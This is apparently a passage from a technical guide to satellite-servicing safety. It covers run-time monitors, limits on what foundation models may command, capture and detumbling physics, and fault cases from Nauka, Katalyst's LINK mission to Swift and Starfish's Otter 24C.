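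In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) used a learned controller outside the station to control where a small satellite called InnoCube pointed. InnoCube launched in January 2025 into a 520 km orbit and had no other craft nearby. Wang and colleagues note that an independent monitor was ready to stop the controller but never had to, so the flight provides little evidence of how well the monitor works. The flight did expose a hardware problem, as the satellite's reaction wheels, which turn it by spinning up or down, sometimes took up to 20 seconds to start. A servicer moving at 0.1 m/s would travel an extra 2 m if it began braking 20 seconds late.

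### When the guarantee fails

All of these guarantees assume, first, that the state estimate is right. Just before DART hit its target, its navigation system estimated that it was 130 m away and retreating. A barrier filter using that estimate would have passed every command unchanged, so NASA's advice to give collision avoidance its own sensors applies to the monitor too.

The limits on error and disturbance must also be ones that the real values never exceed. Wang and colleagues point out that a navigation filter's own uncertainty estimate doesn't provide such a limit. Suppose engineers set the 0.3 m allowance at three times a standard error of 0.1 m. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a servicer taking ten readings a second will overestimate the range by more than 0.3 m about once every 75 seconds.

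Thruster failures change the result even more. If a fault halves the braking, the stopping distance rises from 1.0 to 1.5 m at 0.1 m/s, and from 2.7 to 4.7 m at 0.2 m/s. Engineers can allow for this by designing the monitor to assume the weaker braking from the start. The servicer would then have to approach at no more than about 0.07 m/s to stop within 1.0 m.

Finally, the backup itself may be unsafe. InnoCube's monitor would have let the satellite tumble until operators reset it, which was acceptable because its solar panels would still have supplied enough power. But near the tumbling satellite from the earlier example, a panel could strike a servicer that had stopped perfectly within its reach, since the panel's tip, 3 m from the spin axis, moves at about 10 cm/s. There the backup has to be a retreat along a clear path, and the monitor has to trigger it while that path is still open.

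### What foundation models may command

Developers train foundation models, such as the large models behind chatbots, on broad data and reuse them for many tasks. In their October 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues give these models a useful but limited role in space robotics. A model may interpret an instruction, choose a task or suggest where to grip. Local software handles fast control. It checks each command's units, limits and the age of its data, and can reject or interrupt the command. Collision avoidance and the response to contact also need local feedback.

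The survey doesn't rule out direct motion commands, and several of the systems it covers use them, with mixed results. In one simulated test, a model that chose torque levels directly succeeded in none of 20 attempts. It succeeded in 9 of 20 when it chose among ready-made skills and also had a simulator to help it. In another simulation, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, completed 24 of 50 tasks when it could accept or correct a specialised robot policy's proposals, and 13 when it gave the commands itself. On a different set of tasks, direct control did better.

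Slowness is a firmer reason not to let these models command the thrusters directly. One video-based planner took 16 seconds to choose each action for a robot arm on the ground. In that time, a servicer closing at 0.1 m/s travels 1.6 m, more than its stopping distance. The delay matters less when the model only chooses a skill, because a tested local controller then carries it out. Skill choice still needs monitoring, since one of six inspection runs ended in a collision in ground trials of SpaceMind, an agent that chooses skills for a wheeled robot.

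Misinterpreted instructions are harder for a monitor to catch. OrbitTAMP uses a language model to turn written instructions into mission settings, which can include the size of the keep-out zone, and a conventional optimiser then plans the path. In tests on two sets of 100 commands, the best model got the settings exactly right for 98 commands in each set, while another did so for 78 and 70. Wang and colleagues observe that some wrong settings still pass the automatic checks, and the optimiser then plans correctly from those settings. If the model sets the keep-out zone to 6 m when the operator meant 16 m, a monitor that takes its limit from the same settings will enforce 6 m.

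A cautious mission could divide authority like this:

| Output of the model | Condition for using it |
| --- | --- |
| Advice to operators | They decide whether to act on it |
| A skill, such as "inspect the far side" | Local software confirms that the skill's starting conditions hold |
| A place to grip | The servicer measures the spot itself, and a conventional planner finds a safe path |
| Mission settings | A person approves them before the approach starts |
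| Thrust or torque | Only far from the target, with the monitor active |
| The monitor's limits, or its off switch | Never |

The closest a foundation model has come to operational use is on Mars, where the Perseverance rover completed a drive that engineers planned with help from Anthropic's model Claude. The model ran on Earth, and the team checked the route on a digital copy of the rover before sending it. Operators could prepare and check an inspection plan the same way while the servicer waits at a hold point, but not during the last few metres. None of the foundation models in the survey has controlled a spacecraft near another in orbit. The learned controllers that flew on Astrobee and InnoCube were small networks, each built for a single job.

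## Capturing the target and controlling the joined craft

To capture its target, a servicer has to touch an object it has so far avoided, then steer a heavier joined craft whose mass and balance it only partly knows. *Grasping and Stabilizing Tumbling Objects with Rotating-Base Multi-Arm Space Manipulators* (2026) divides the job into pre-capture, contact (from first touch to a secure grip) and post-capture. Researchers have studied each phase at length, but linking all three under several constraints at once remains a major challenge. This matters for safety because the right response to a fault changes from one phase to the next.

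### The steps and the ways back

The 1 cm/s limit in the first row comes from the worked example below.

| Step | Condition for going on | Way back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match the target's motion | The grip point moves at under 1 cm/s relative to the gripper for one full turn of the target | Retreat along the clear path |
| Choose the grip point | Close-up images show an intact, strong part that the arm can reach | Try the second choice, or retreat |
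| Make contact | The jaws surround the part, and the cameras and force sensors agree | Open the jaws, withdraw the arm and back away |
| Absorb the remaining motion | The force stays under its limit and the part doesn't slip | Let the arm yield further, and open the jaws only if the way out is clear |
| Lock | The latch sensors read closed and a gentle pull confirms it | Unlatch and back away while the two craft are still nearly motionless relative to each other |
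| Take control | The target's thrusters are off, and a test push has shown the joined mass | Stop thrusting, keep hold and coast |

Operators can pick two or three grip points from the inspection pictures before they arm the gripper, so the servicer only has to confirm one. During the first three steps, the servicer should respond to a fault by backing away from the target, but by the last step it should hold on. The software therefore needs a definite moment to switch from one response to the other, and the natural choice is when the gripper locks.

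### A target turning at 4 degrees per second

Suppose a dead satellite 4 m long tumbles end over end at 4 degrees per second, or once every 90 seconds. A grip point on its end face, 2 m from the spin axis, moves at

v = ωr = 0.0698 × 2 ≈ 0.14 m/s

where ω is the turning rate in radians per second and r is the distance from the axis.

The servicer could fly in a circle to stay in front of that end. With its centre 5 m from the axis, it would have to accelerate inwards at ω² × 5 ≈ 0.024 m/s², more than twice the braking assumed in the last section. A 3,000 kg servicer would burn about 2 kg of propellant a minute doing this. Waiting on the line of the spin axis and rolling at the target's rate uses much less propellant. The grip point then looks almost still, and an arm can reach it. This works less well if the target wobbles, because the axis keeps moving.

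We assume the jaws have 3 cm of clearance and take one second to close. If the servicer doesn't match the target's motion at all, the grip point crosses that clearance in 0.2 seconds. To keep the grip point within the jaws until they close, the speed mismatch has to be below 3 cm/s, and a limit of 1 cm/s leaves some margin.

The average force during contact is F = mv/t, where v is now the mismatch in speed, t is how long the contact takes to remove it, and m is the effective mass at the grip point:

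1/m = 1/m_s + 1/m_t + r²/I

We assume a servicer mass m_s of 3,000 kg and a target mass m_t of 2,000 kg, close to the figures that the launch-tracking site Next Spaceflight gives for the Mission Robotic Vehicle and a typical client. We also assume that the target's moment of inertia I, its resistance to being turned, is 4,000 kg·m². The effective mass is about 545 kg, lower than the mass of either craft because a push on the end of the target mostly turns it. The formula ignores any turning of the servicer, which would lower the force a little.

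| Mismatch | Time before the point crosses 3 cm | Shortest contact that keeps the average force under 100 N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 cm/s (no matching) | 0.2 s | 0.76 s |
| 5 cm/s | 0.6 s | 0.27 s |
| 1 cm/s | 3 s | 0.05 s |

In the first row, the grip point would hit the side of the jaws long before they closed, and the arm would have to give way by about 5 cm to limit the force. The impact would also change the target's spin by about 2 degrees per second, so the servicer would have to back off and measure the tumble again. At 1 cm/s, a failed grip changes the spin by less than 0.2 degrees per second, so a second attempt is much easier.

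Engineers lengthen the contact with impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring with a damper. Ignoring the damper, the peak force is v√(mK), where K is the spring's stiffness. At 1 cm/s, an arm with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m gives way by about 7 mm, and the peak force is 7 N. If the arm is a hundred times stiffer, the peak is 74 N. The damper keeps the arm from springing back and pushing the target away. However, a very soft arm takes longer to settle and holds its position less precisely.

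### What to hold on to

The grip methods differ most in what they demand of the target and in whether the servicer can undo them.

| Method | What the target must have | Can the servicer let go? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Docking fixture | A matching fixture and a steady attitude | Yes, by design |
| Engine nozzle | An open, undamaged nozzle and a steady attitude | Yes, by withdrawing the probe |
| Launch-adapter ring | An exposed ring on the face that once joined the rocket | Yes, by opening the jaws |
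| Arm on some other part | A strong part within reach, moving slowly enough to follow | Yes, unless the jaws jam or the part bends around them |
| Net | Little except a suitable size | Only by cutting the tether, which leaves the net on the target |
| Harpoon | A wall that it can pierce without hitting a tank | Only by cutting the tether, which leaves the harpoon in the wall |

Nets and harpoons require the least of the target, which makes them attractive for targets that are tumbling fast. But a tether can only pull, so the servicer can't steer the target with it, and the two craft can collide if it goes slack. Harpooning an occupied cabin is unacceptable. The docking port is the obvious place to attach instead, because it is built to take the load and the crew may be able to leave through it.

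Northrop Grumman's two Mission Extension Vehicles each captured a client by pushing a probe into its engine nozzle. A robotic arm tolerates more movement than a probe, but the arms in regular use still catch cooperative craft under human control. For example, NASA assigned two astronauts to operate the International Space Station's arm for a Cygnus cargo ship due on 1 December 2026.

The launch-adapter ring is probably the best place to grip an ordinary dead satellite. It is strong enough to have carried the satellite through launch, and most satellites have something like it.

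### From RescueSat to the Mission Robotic Vehicle

The US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) settled on the ring more than 20 years ago. According to the laboratory's *From Sketch Pad to Launch Pad* (2026), DARPA paid in 2002 for RescueSat, a small study on saving expensive satellites stuck in the wrong orbit. The study grew into the SUMO programme, in which DARPA asked for a robot that could dock with any satellite. Because satellites have no common design, the engineers ruled out nets and harpoons. They then realised that every satellite had once been bolted to a rocket, so they aimed for the ring or the bolt holes.

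DARPA wanted to see the robot grip mock-ups of two types of satellite. Harsh lighting and wrinkled thermal blankets caused errors in the vision software, and in rehearsal the system succeeded in about two of every three attempts. In the demonstration it succeeded three times out of three, and DARPA's director approved the next phase. If attempts are independent, a system that succeeds two times in three will succeed three times in a row about 30 per cent of the time. The demonstration therefore showed that the idea was feasible but provided little evidence about the system's reliability.

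The team then had to redesign its algorithms because processors built for space are much slower than a laptop's. From 2005 a follow-on programme, FREND, produced a prototype flight arm, which passed environmental testing in 2008. By 2016 the arm was gripping a launch-adapter ring in ground tests without human guidance (Parry, 2016, *NRL engineers to lead payload development for robotic servicing of geosynchronous satellites*).

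NRL's robotic arms secured a mock client satellite on air bearings without making it drift, and simulations of the orbital environment indicated that any static discharge between the two craft would be small. Critics had argued that a satellite would float away at first touch, or that a discharge would wreck both craft's electronics. The laboratory says that the system "thrived in zero-gravity", but it was tested on the ground, where an air-bearing floor lets a craft slide freely only in the horizontal plane. The engineers also found that moving the arm can set a satellite's solar panels swinging, and wrote flight software to correct for it.

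DARPA committed to a flight payload in 2015 and chose SpaceLogistics, a Northrop Grumman company, as its partner in 2019. NRL finished the payload on 8 October 2024, according to *NRL Completes Development of Robotics Capable of Servicing Satellites* (Pasquini, 2024). SpaceLogistics joined the payload to its own spacecraft to make the Mission Robotic Vehicle (MRV), which launched on a Falcon 9 rocket on 21 July 2026.

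MRV has two seven-jointed arms and a set of interchangeable tools. Its tasks include inspection, repair, upgrades and relocation, and it is expected to operate for more than ten years, according to DARPA's *Robotic Servicing of Geosynchronous Satellites Lifts Off* (2026). Its first commercial job is to fit three Mission Extension Pods, which are small propulsion units, to ageing communications satellites. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to launch novel geosynchronous robotic servicing satellite on decade-long mission* (2026) reports that the clients include Optus of Australia and SES of Luxembourg. Spaceflight Now says a pod can add up to eight years to a satellite's life, while DARPA says "six or more".

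The pods fly to geosynchronous orbit separately, and MRV will collect them one at a time (ETV Bharat, *Private Mission Launches To Extend Life Of Out-Of-Gas Communication Satellites*, 2026). For each installation, MRV must therefore catch two craft and leave them joined to each other. Its arms have not yet gripped a satellite in space, because it is still raising its orbit with electric thrusters and should arrive by mid-2027. Its first work there will be DARPA's own demonstrations.

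These clients still work and are only short of fuel. Even a perfect record with them would not show whether MRV could catch a tumbling satellite. Northrop Grumman envisions using later versions to remove dead satellites. Other companies are also trying to grip craft that were not built for docking. Katalyst, for example, designed LINK to catch NASA's Swift telescope. The Vanguard USA's *Space Force Plans First GEO Refueling Demo in 2027* (2026) reports that Starfish Space's Otter is due to move the weather satellite EWS-G1 to a disposal orbit in 2027.

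### Steering a craft of unknown mass

Once the servicer locks on to the tumbling satellite from the worked example, both craft are rolling at 4 degrees per second. The target's angular momentum is Iω = 4,000 × 0.0698 ≈ 279 N·m·s, all of which must pass through the grip. If the grip can safely carry a torque of 10 N·m (assumed), stopping the target takes at least 28 seconds. *Coordination Control of Free-Flyer Manipulators* (2023) explains that such a limit is needed because too much torque could damage the target or the arm.

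Some control schemes then transfer the pair's angular momentum to the servicer's reaction wheels. If we assume the servicer's moment of inertia about the roll axis is 3,000 kg·m², the pair has about 490 N·m·s to remove. Wheels with an assumed capacity of 100 N·m·s would absorb only a fifth of that, and thrusters would have to remove the rest. A servicer with two arms can also slow the target by friction before gripping it firmly, as *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

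Most of these methods depend on the target's mass properties, which are unknown for real debris. Watching the target tumble shows where its centre of mass is and how its moments of inertia compare with each other. But a light target and a heavy one of the same shape tumble in the same way, so the servicer can measure the mass only by pushing the target.

A small test push can be used to estimate the target's mass and how far off-centre the thrust is. If a 3,000 kg servicer pushes with 20 N of thrust and the joined craft accelerates at 4 mm/s², the total mass is 5,000 kg, so the target's mass is 2,000 kg. If the acceleration is 3.3 mm/s², the target's mass is about 3,000 kg. With the joint centre of mass 20 cm to one side of the thrust line, and an assumed moment of inertia of 27,000 kg·m² for the pair, a 30-second push would leave the craft turning at about a quarter of a degree per second.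 Operators would want to discover this before a long disposal burn.

The adaptive controller in *Adaptive Robot Detumbling of a Non-Rigid Satellite* (2024) adjusts itself as it learns. It can bring a satellite to rest without exact values for the satellite's properties or for where the tugs are attached, and it allows for a target that flexes. Designers still have to limit how hard such a controller may push while its estimates are poor. The run-time monitor must also use the combined mass after capture. Thrusters that can brake the servicer at 0.01 m/s² on its own can brake it at only 0.006 m/s² with a 2,000 kg target attached, so a monitor that still uses the old mass will start braking too late.

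### Why letting go can be worse

Opening the jaws is usually the right emergency response before the lock, but doing so afterwards can cause the collision that the operators were trying to prevent.

Suppose the joined craft are turning end over end at 1 degree per second, with their centres 4 m apart, when a fault makes the servicer release its grip. The centres separate at only 7 cm/s. A minute later they are still less than 6 m apart and both craft have turned through 60 degrees, so a 6 m solar panel on either could strike the other. If they separate directly towards or away from the Earth, then according to the relative-motion equations they return to within about 4 m of each other one orbit later. A spin-axis grip is worse, because two craft rolling together about the same line have almost no separation speed and stay side by side while they spin.

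Releasing a target halfway through a disposal burn can leave it in an orbit that dips into the atmosphere, with nobody controlling where the debris will land. An occupied capsule would drift again if released, and its occupants would have less air than before the capture.

The gripper should therefore be easy to pull free if power fails before the lock, but stay shut without power afterward. Letting go is still right in a few cases, such as when the target's tank is about to burst, but the servicer should first slow the rotation if it can and then leave under thrust.

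### Nauka's thrusters, three hours after docking

The Russian laboratory module Nauka docked with the International Space Station at 9:29 am US Eastern time on 29 July 2021. At 12:45 pm, while cosmonauts were checking the seal for leaks, controllers noticed that Nauka's thrusters were firing, according to NASA's *Space Station Stable After Earlier Unplanned MLM Thruster Firing* (2021).

SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire That Changed ISS Attitude* (2021) quotes the official Russian explanation that a brief software failure caused Nauka to carry out a command to fire its engines and withdraw. Withdrawing would have been sensible during the approach, but Nauka was already docked to a station with seven people aboard.

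Controllers could not switch off Nauka's thrusters because they hadn't yet set up a way to send the module commands through the station, and its next pass over a Russian ground station was about 70 minutes away. They countered with the Zvezda module's thrusters, then added those of a docked Progress cargo ship, which had more leverage. Nauka's thrusters stopped after about 20 minutes, according to Odyssey, a contractor whose engineers were on the control team. The Weather Network's *Space Station tumbled end-over-end due to Russian module thruster glitch* says the module had run out of fuel.

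NASA first said that the station had tilted by 45 degrees, but later corrected the figure to about 540 degrees, or one and a half turns. The agency maintained that the crew was never in danger, while the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell told Gizmodo that losing attitude control "risks breakup" of the whole structure. The station was undamaged, but this is only partly reassuring because nobody had been able to command the thrusters to stop.

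A salvage craft would have less time to respond than the station did, because it is so much lighter. The station turned at about half a degree per second. If one 10 N thruster on the target stuck open 2 m from the centre of the joined craft in the earlier example, the pair would be turning at about 2.5 degrees per second after a minute, which is roughly when operators could first respond. Before the latch closes, the servicer should have confirmation that the target's thruster valves are shut or its tanks are empty, or have enough thrust to counteract the target's thrusters. Its software should also disable its own retreat manoeuvre as soon as the latch closes, so that a late abort command can't set the joined craft turning, as Nauka's did to the station.

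## Surviving faults on board the rescuer

When a software failure set off Nauka's thrusters, the station had enough healthy thrusters to resist them until they stopped. A servicer has far fewer spares, and it has to deal with faults itself when it is near its target or out of radio contact. Onboard faults ended the missions of two servicers launched in 2026, LINK and Otter 24C, before either began a close approach.

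### Finding a fault and responding to it

Spacecraft engineers divide the handling of onboard faults into fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR). Detection means noticing that something is wrong, isolation means working out which part is responsible, and recovery means restoring control or reaching a safe state.

Suppose the software commands a reaction wheel to turn the servicer, but the gyroscopes measure no turn. The fault may be in the wheel, its power supply or the gyroscopes. The software can check the gyroscopes against a camera that tracks stars, then check whether the wheel is drawing current. If the gyroscopes are right and no current is flowing, the power supply has probably failed, and switching to a spare wheel on the same supply may not help.

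Detection limits trade detection speed against false alarms. If a check runs ten times a second and its limit is three standard errors, a healthy wheel will exceed the limit about once every 37 seconds. If the software waits for three breaches in a row, false alarms fall to about one every two months, and a real fault takes only 0.2 seconds longer to detect. These figures assume independent errors, but real errors often come in runs, as they do in pose estimates, so engineers need flight-like data to set the limit.

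Recovery usually starts with the mildest remedy, such as restarting a unit. If that fails, the software switches to a spare, and as a last resort it gives up the task. Near a target, the rescuer may not have time to try these in turn.

### Failing safe or carrying on

A fail-safe system responds to a fault by stopping its task and entering a harmless state. A fail-operational system continues the task, perhaps more slowly. Two computers that compare outputs are enough to make the servicer fail-safe, because it can stop when they disagree. With three, the two that agree can outvote the third and continue, unless all three share the same software mistake.

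Failing safe takes less equipment, but it works only where a harmless state is within reach. A servicer on a passively safe path is already in such a state, but one that is 10 m from its target and closing has to keep working long enough to get away. The gyroscopes, thrusters, computer and power supply it needs to retreat must therefore be fail-operational, even if the arm only fails safe. The fault-tolerance rules described earlier determine how many failures each must survive.

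A crewed rescue needs more fail-operational equipment. If the crew's air won't last until a second attempt, the servicer may have to complete the capture despite a failed part.

### Why safe mode can cause a collision

Most spacecraft have a safe mode, in which they stop work, switch off whatever isn't essential, turn their solar panels to the Sun and wait for instructions. This suits a craft flying alone, because lack of power is its most pressing danger and drifting a few kilometres harms nobody. Near a target, each part of the routine can cause trouble:

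- Stopping work ends both the tracking of the target and the braking. A servicer 10 m behind its target and closing at 5 cm/s would hit it about two minutes later, if the craft touch when their centres are 4 m apart.
- Turning to the Sun points the cameras away from the target and swings the servicer's panels, which may strike a target that they had cleared before the turn.
- The turn can also push the servicer off its path. Suppose a 150 kg servicer with a moment of inertia of 100 kg·m² starts turning at half a degree per second, using one thruster half a metre from its centre. It also picks up about 1.2 cm/s of sideways speed. As the relative-motion equations showed, 1 cm/s along the line of flight can carry a craft 168 m in one orbit.
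- Waiting for instructions leaves the servicer drifting for as long as the operators have no link.

Power is less urgent than the usual routine implies. Assuming the battery holds 500 watt-hours and the load is 250 watts, the servicer can run for two hours without sunlight, so it can retreat first and then turn to face the Sun.

The servicer may have to retreat without working cameras, so its software should keep an up-to-date escape burn in memory that survives a restart. However, the stored burn may no longer be valid when the computer comes back. The satellite in the earlier example turns once every three minutes, so it would turn 80 degrees during a 40-second restart, and a solar panel might then block the escape path. Close to a tumbling target, a second computer should therefore already be running and ready to take over.

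| Where the fault occurs | Is the usual safe mode acceptable? | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Far approach, on a path that misses the target | Yes | Enter safe mode at once |
| Circling the line of flight at 50 m | For a limited time, if the turn to the Sun doesn't push the craft | Turn with wheels or paired thrusters, and leave before errors build up |
| Hold point directly behind the target | No, because a difference in drag can bring the craft together | Retreat, then enter safe mode |
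| Final approach | No, because contact may be minutes away | Retreat along the clear path, then enter safe mode |
| After the gripper locks | No, because the turn could strain the grip | Stop thrusting, keep hold and coast |

The software's record of the current phase must also survive a restart. Otherwise, a servicer that restarts after capture may try to pull away from a target it is still holding.

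### LINK's attempt to save Swift

NASA's Swift telescope, launched in 2004 at a cost of 364 million dollars, studied gamma-ray bursts, brief and extremely powerful explosions in distant space. It had no engine and nothing designed for a robot to grip. Strong solar activity had swelled the upper atmosphere, and the extra drag was pulling the telescope down. In early 2026, NASA stopped observations and turned Swift to reduce drag while waiting for help.

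NASA's 30-million-dollar contract with Katalyst, dated 25 September 2025, called for a three-armed servicer, LINK, to catch Swift and raise it to 600 km (Smith, 2026, *Swift Rescue Mission May Not Have Succeeded, But No Regrets*). Katalyst designed, built and tested LINK within nine months (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. robotic spacecraft LINK reenters Earth atmosphere*). Before launch, Kieran Wilson, who led the mission at Katalyst, said that the company's earlier programmes had had problems with power and communications. He said most of the engineers worried about such basics because a craft whose basics work gives them freedom to solve later problems (Ars Technica, reposted by SoylentNews, 2026).

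LINK launched on 3 July 2026 on a Pegasus XL, a rocket released from an aircraft. About a week later, a switch powering one of the spacecraft's three reaction wheels failed. Katalyst changed the software and operating procedures, and NASA (2026) then reported that attitude control was stable and communications reliable.

A second set of faults began around 25 July, when a valve in the cold-gas thruster system stopped responding and LINK began spinning about several axes at roughly 9 degrees per second. The spin interrupted communications, and the spacecraft's core systems reset. LINK still had power but was left with only one usable wheel and part of its cold-gas system.

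Accounts differ on the order of events. *Private spacecraft burns up in Earth's atmosphere* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, puts the loss of both wheels before the valve fault. Wilson told a National Academies committee that the second power-switch failure came after the valve fault and was "downstream" of it. His account is probably better, since he led the mission. It also suggests that a propulsion fault contributed to an electrical one, a link that a team analysing each subsystem separately could easily miss.

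Katalyst slowed the spin with one of LINK's three electric thrusters, which it had installed to raise the orbit. The thruster's mount could tilt in two directions, so engineers could aim its thrust to one side of the centre of mass and turn the craft. According to *No-Go for Katalyst's Reboost of NASA's Swift Observatory* (2026), the spin had slowed to about 4 degrees per second within 48 hours of the company's 28 July statement, and to 1.47 degrees per second by 5 August. The team kept the craft spinning at that rate while it prepared new control software.

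LINK's remaining wheel and thrusters had to take over the work of the failed parts. Engineers reassigned that work, retuned the controller and planned to check it in simulation before using it, according to Katalyst's updates, reposted in *Swift observatory changes operations ahead of planned orbit reboost* (2026). The engineers uploaded the software on 11 August. By then Swift had sunk to about 347 km, and raising it would have become harder below about 300 km.

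On 19 August, NASA and Katalyst announced that LINK would not capture or boost Swift. Restoring control had left too little propellant for a worthwhile boost, and the team doubted that LINK could grip the telescope effectively. Ghonhee Lee, Katalyst's chief executive, said the decision had developed over about two weeks.

LINK later passed within 12 to 15 km of Swift, and NASA (2026) ruled out a closer approach. Katalyst took pictures, deployed all three arms, fired the three electric thrusters together and rehearsed captures with the grippers. At 12 km, LINK had not begun the close approach, so its distance from Swift doesn't support Wilson's statement that the team had come "very, very close" to a rescue. The flight showed that the arms could move, but not that LINK could measure Swift's pose at close range or take hold of it.

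On 25 September, Katalyst announced that LINK had re-entered after 85 days in orbit. Swift had resumed observing and continued until 20 October. It re-entered over North Sumatra on 4 November, and Live Science's *Swift has fallen* (2026) says there were no reports of damage or injury.

The timing of the faults kept Swift safe from LINK. LINK's solar array was about 6 m across, so its tips were moving at about 47 cm/s when the spacecraft spun at 9 degrees per second. If the valve had failed a few metres from Swift, the array could have struck the telescope long before anyone slowed the spin.

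### The burned-out switches

Lee told Foust (2026), in an interview for *Learning from a satellite servicing mission's failure*, that "immense thermal loading" on the power electronics had burned out switches, which kept the first wheel from operating. He said the wheels themselves did not malfunction. He blamed an interaction between the flight software, the guidance and control system and the hardware, in conditions that had not occurred in ground tests. The second wheel failed in a "slightly different" situation, which he didn't explain.

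An interaction of this kind can occur even when each part meets its own specification. Suppose a controller repeatedly speeds up and slows down a wheel, making it draw bursts of current. A switch carrying that current produces heat at a rate of I²R, where I is the current and R is the switch's resistance. With an assumed resistance of 0.05 ohms, 2 amps produce 0.2 watts and 6 amps produce 1.8 watts. In a vacuum, no air carries that heat away. The control engineers might see accurate pointing while the switch slowly overheats. Katalyst has not said that this happened on LINK.

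Lee and Wilson's explanations don't identify the commands that overheated the electronics or the reason the valve stopped responding. They also don't include how much propellant LINK carried, how much was in reserve or how much the recovery used. Nautilus (2026) observes that public reports don't show whether the hurried schedule contributed to the faults. More time would plausibly have allowed more testing, but a slower programme might still have missed this problem.

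### What a long recovery costs

A simple calculation shows why losing the wheels can use more propellant than the spin does. The values are assumed, not LINK's. The servicer has a moment of inertia I of 100 kg·m² and cold-gas thrusters at a distance r of 0.5 m from its centre. The thrusters' specific impulse, a measure of how much push they get from each kilogram of propellant, is 60 seconds. Multiplying that by standard gravity gives an exhaust speed c of about 589 m/s.

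The propellant needed to stop a spin of ω radians per second is

m = Iω/(rc)

At 9 degrees per second, ω is 0.157 rad/s and the answer is about 0.05 kg. This ideal figure assumes a spin about one axis and perfectly timed thrusters, but even ten times as much would be only half a kilogram.

Now suppose the same servicer has to hold its attitude against a small, steady torque τ of 0.001 N·m. A drag force of 0.005 N acting 20 cm from the centre of mass would be enough to cause it. Over a time t, the thrusters use

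m = τt/(rc)

For 30 days this comes to about 9 kg.

| Job | Ideal propellant |
| --- | --- |
| Stop a 9-degree-per-second spin | 0.05 kg |
| Abort and return, for a 150 kg servicer changing its speed by 40 cm/s in total | 0.1 kg |
| Hold attitude for 10 days | 2.9 kg |
| Hold attitude for 17 days | 5.0 kg |
| Hold attitude for 30 days | 8.8 kg |

Reaction wheels alone could not resist this torque for long, because a wheel that can store 10 N·m·s would reach its limit in under three hours. Operators often unload wheels with magnetic rods, which are electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field. Wheels and rods together can resist the torque using only electricity, but a craft that has lost them has to use propellant every day.

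The size of a recovery reserve therefore depends mainly on how long the recovery might take. LINK's team uploaded the new control software about 17 days after the spin began. LINK was spinning the whole time, so the 5 kg in the table isn't an estimate of the propellant it used. Letting a craft turn slowly can save propellant because some disturbances average out, but a servicer can't grip a target while it is letting itself turn.

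Planners can shrink the reserve by shortening the recovery. If they write and test a controller before launch for each likely loss, operators can switch to the matching one within hours. Operators can also reduce the torque by turning the solar panels edge-on to the airflow when the battery allows.

The reserve should be separate from the propellant for the approach and the boost. Before each step, the servicer should have enough propellant for that step, a retreat and the reserve. If it has less, the team should stop preparing for capture. Carrying extra propellant makes the servicer heavier and more expensive to launch. A team racing to reach a falling telescope may reasonably carry less, but it should know how many days of recovery the smaller reserve will allow.

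### How fault protection silenced Otter 24C

Otter 24C was the first full-size Otter servicer from the US company Starfish Space. On a NASA mission called SSPICY, it was due to visit and inspect dead US objects in low Earth orbit and to test a jointed robotic boom. It launched on 1 October 2026, and Starfish made contact but lost it while still checking the spacecraft's systems. By early November, Starfish, NASA and the spacecraft company Astro Digital had concluded that they could not recover Otter 24C, according to *Starfish Space loses contact with 1st 'Otter' servicing spacecraft* (Wall, 2026).

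MeteoWeb's *Addio al satellite Otter* (2026), relaying the findings of NASA and Starfish, reports that the immediate cause was fault-protection software wrongly keeping the radio switched off, so operators couldn't send a correction. Neither article explains what triggered this response or why the software didn't later reverse it.

Fault protection software can reasonably switch off a radio when power is low or the transmitter overheats. Operators can reverse most mistaken responses only if the radio still works, so the software should switch it off only for a limited time. A simple timer, separate from the software, should then turn the receiver back on. The timer also needs its own power switch, or the same fault could disable both.

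Otter 24C failed before it began to approach another object. If its radio had shut down in the same way during an inspection, the servicer would have had to retreat by itself, and operators could not have confirmed that it did so. A servicer without a working radio could become an uncooperative target for a later mission.

### Backups that fail differently

LINK's two lost wheels could turn independently but shared a weakness in the power system. Many spacecraft carry four wheels, set at angles so that any three can turn the craft about every axis. A fourth wheel would help if another wheel's bearing wore out, but it might have failed along with the others if it had used the same kind of switch under the same load. The electric thruster was a more useful backup because it worked differently and its power supply still functioned.

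| Way of turning the servicer | Advantage | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaction wheels | Precise, with no propellant use | Reach their limit under a steady torque |
| Cold-gas thrusters | Act quickly and can also power a retreat | Use a lot of propellant, and a faulty valve can cause a spin |
| Electric thruster on a tilting mount | Uses little propellant | Weak, and needs a lot of electricity |
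| Magnetic rods | No propellant and no moving parts | Weak, especially in geosynchronous orbit, where the Earth's field is a few hundred times fainter than in low orbit |

Starfish had already recovered its small test satellite Otter Pup from a fast spin. In June 2023, Otter Pup left its carrier, the space tug Orbiter SN3, in an emergency release. Payload's *Starfish Breaks Otter Pup's Death Spiral* reports that the satellite was rotating about 100 times faster than normal and tumbled for about six weeks before Starfish stabilised it. GeekWire reported during the recovery that the company planned to rely mainly on magnetic rods to stabilise it. The tug, which Otter Pup was supposed to practise docking with, lost power and then contact. The tug's builder, Launcher, identified software as the likely cause.

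Both recoveries show that a weak backup can save a spacecraft if it has days or weeks to work. Neither backup would have prevented a collision a few metres from a target. To prevent one, a servicer needs a second set of fast thrusters, with its own valves and power switches, that can carry out the whole retreat.

### Testing the parts together

Katalyst's recovery plan included end-to-end simulation and ground tests of the new control software to show how the subsystems would interact. Lee's account of the first failure suggests that the original design needed more of this work. A useful test would run the actual flight software with real wheels and power switches in a vacuum chamber, while a simulator modeled the craft's motion. Engineers would block a valve or disconnect a wheel and measure the currents and temperatures as the controller responded.

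The test has to last long enough for slow effects to appear, because a switch that takes an hour to overheat will pass a ten-minute test. The fault-protection software needs the same testing, including false alarms and a restart in the middle of each response. For a case like Otter 24C's, engineers would feed the software a false reading that makes it switch off the radio, then wait to see whether the receiver comes back on without their help.

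## Command links and human override

Because Otter 24C's radio stayed off, its operators could neither monitor nor command the craft. Every form of human override requires a working link and someone who notices in time that an override is needed.

### The path of one command

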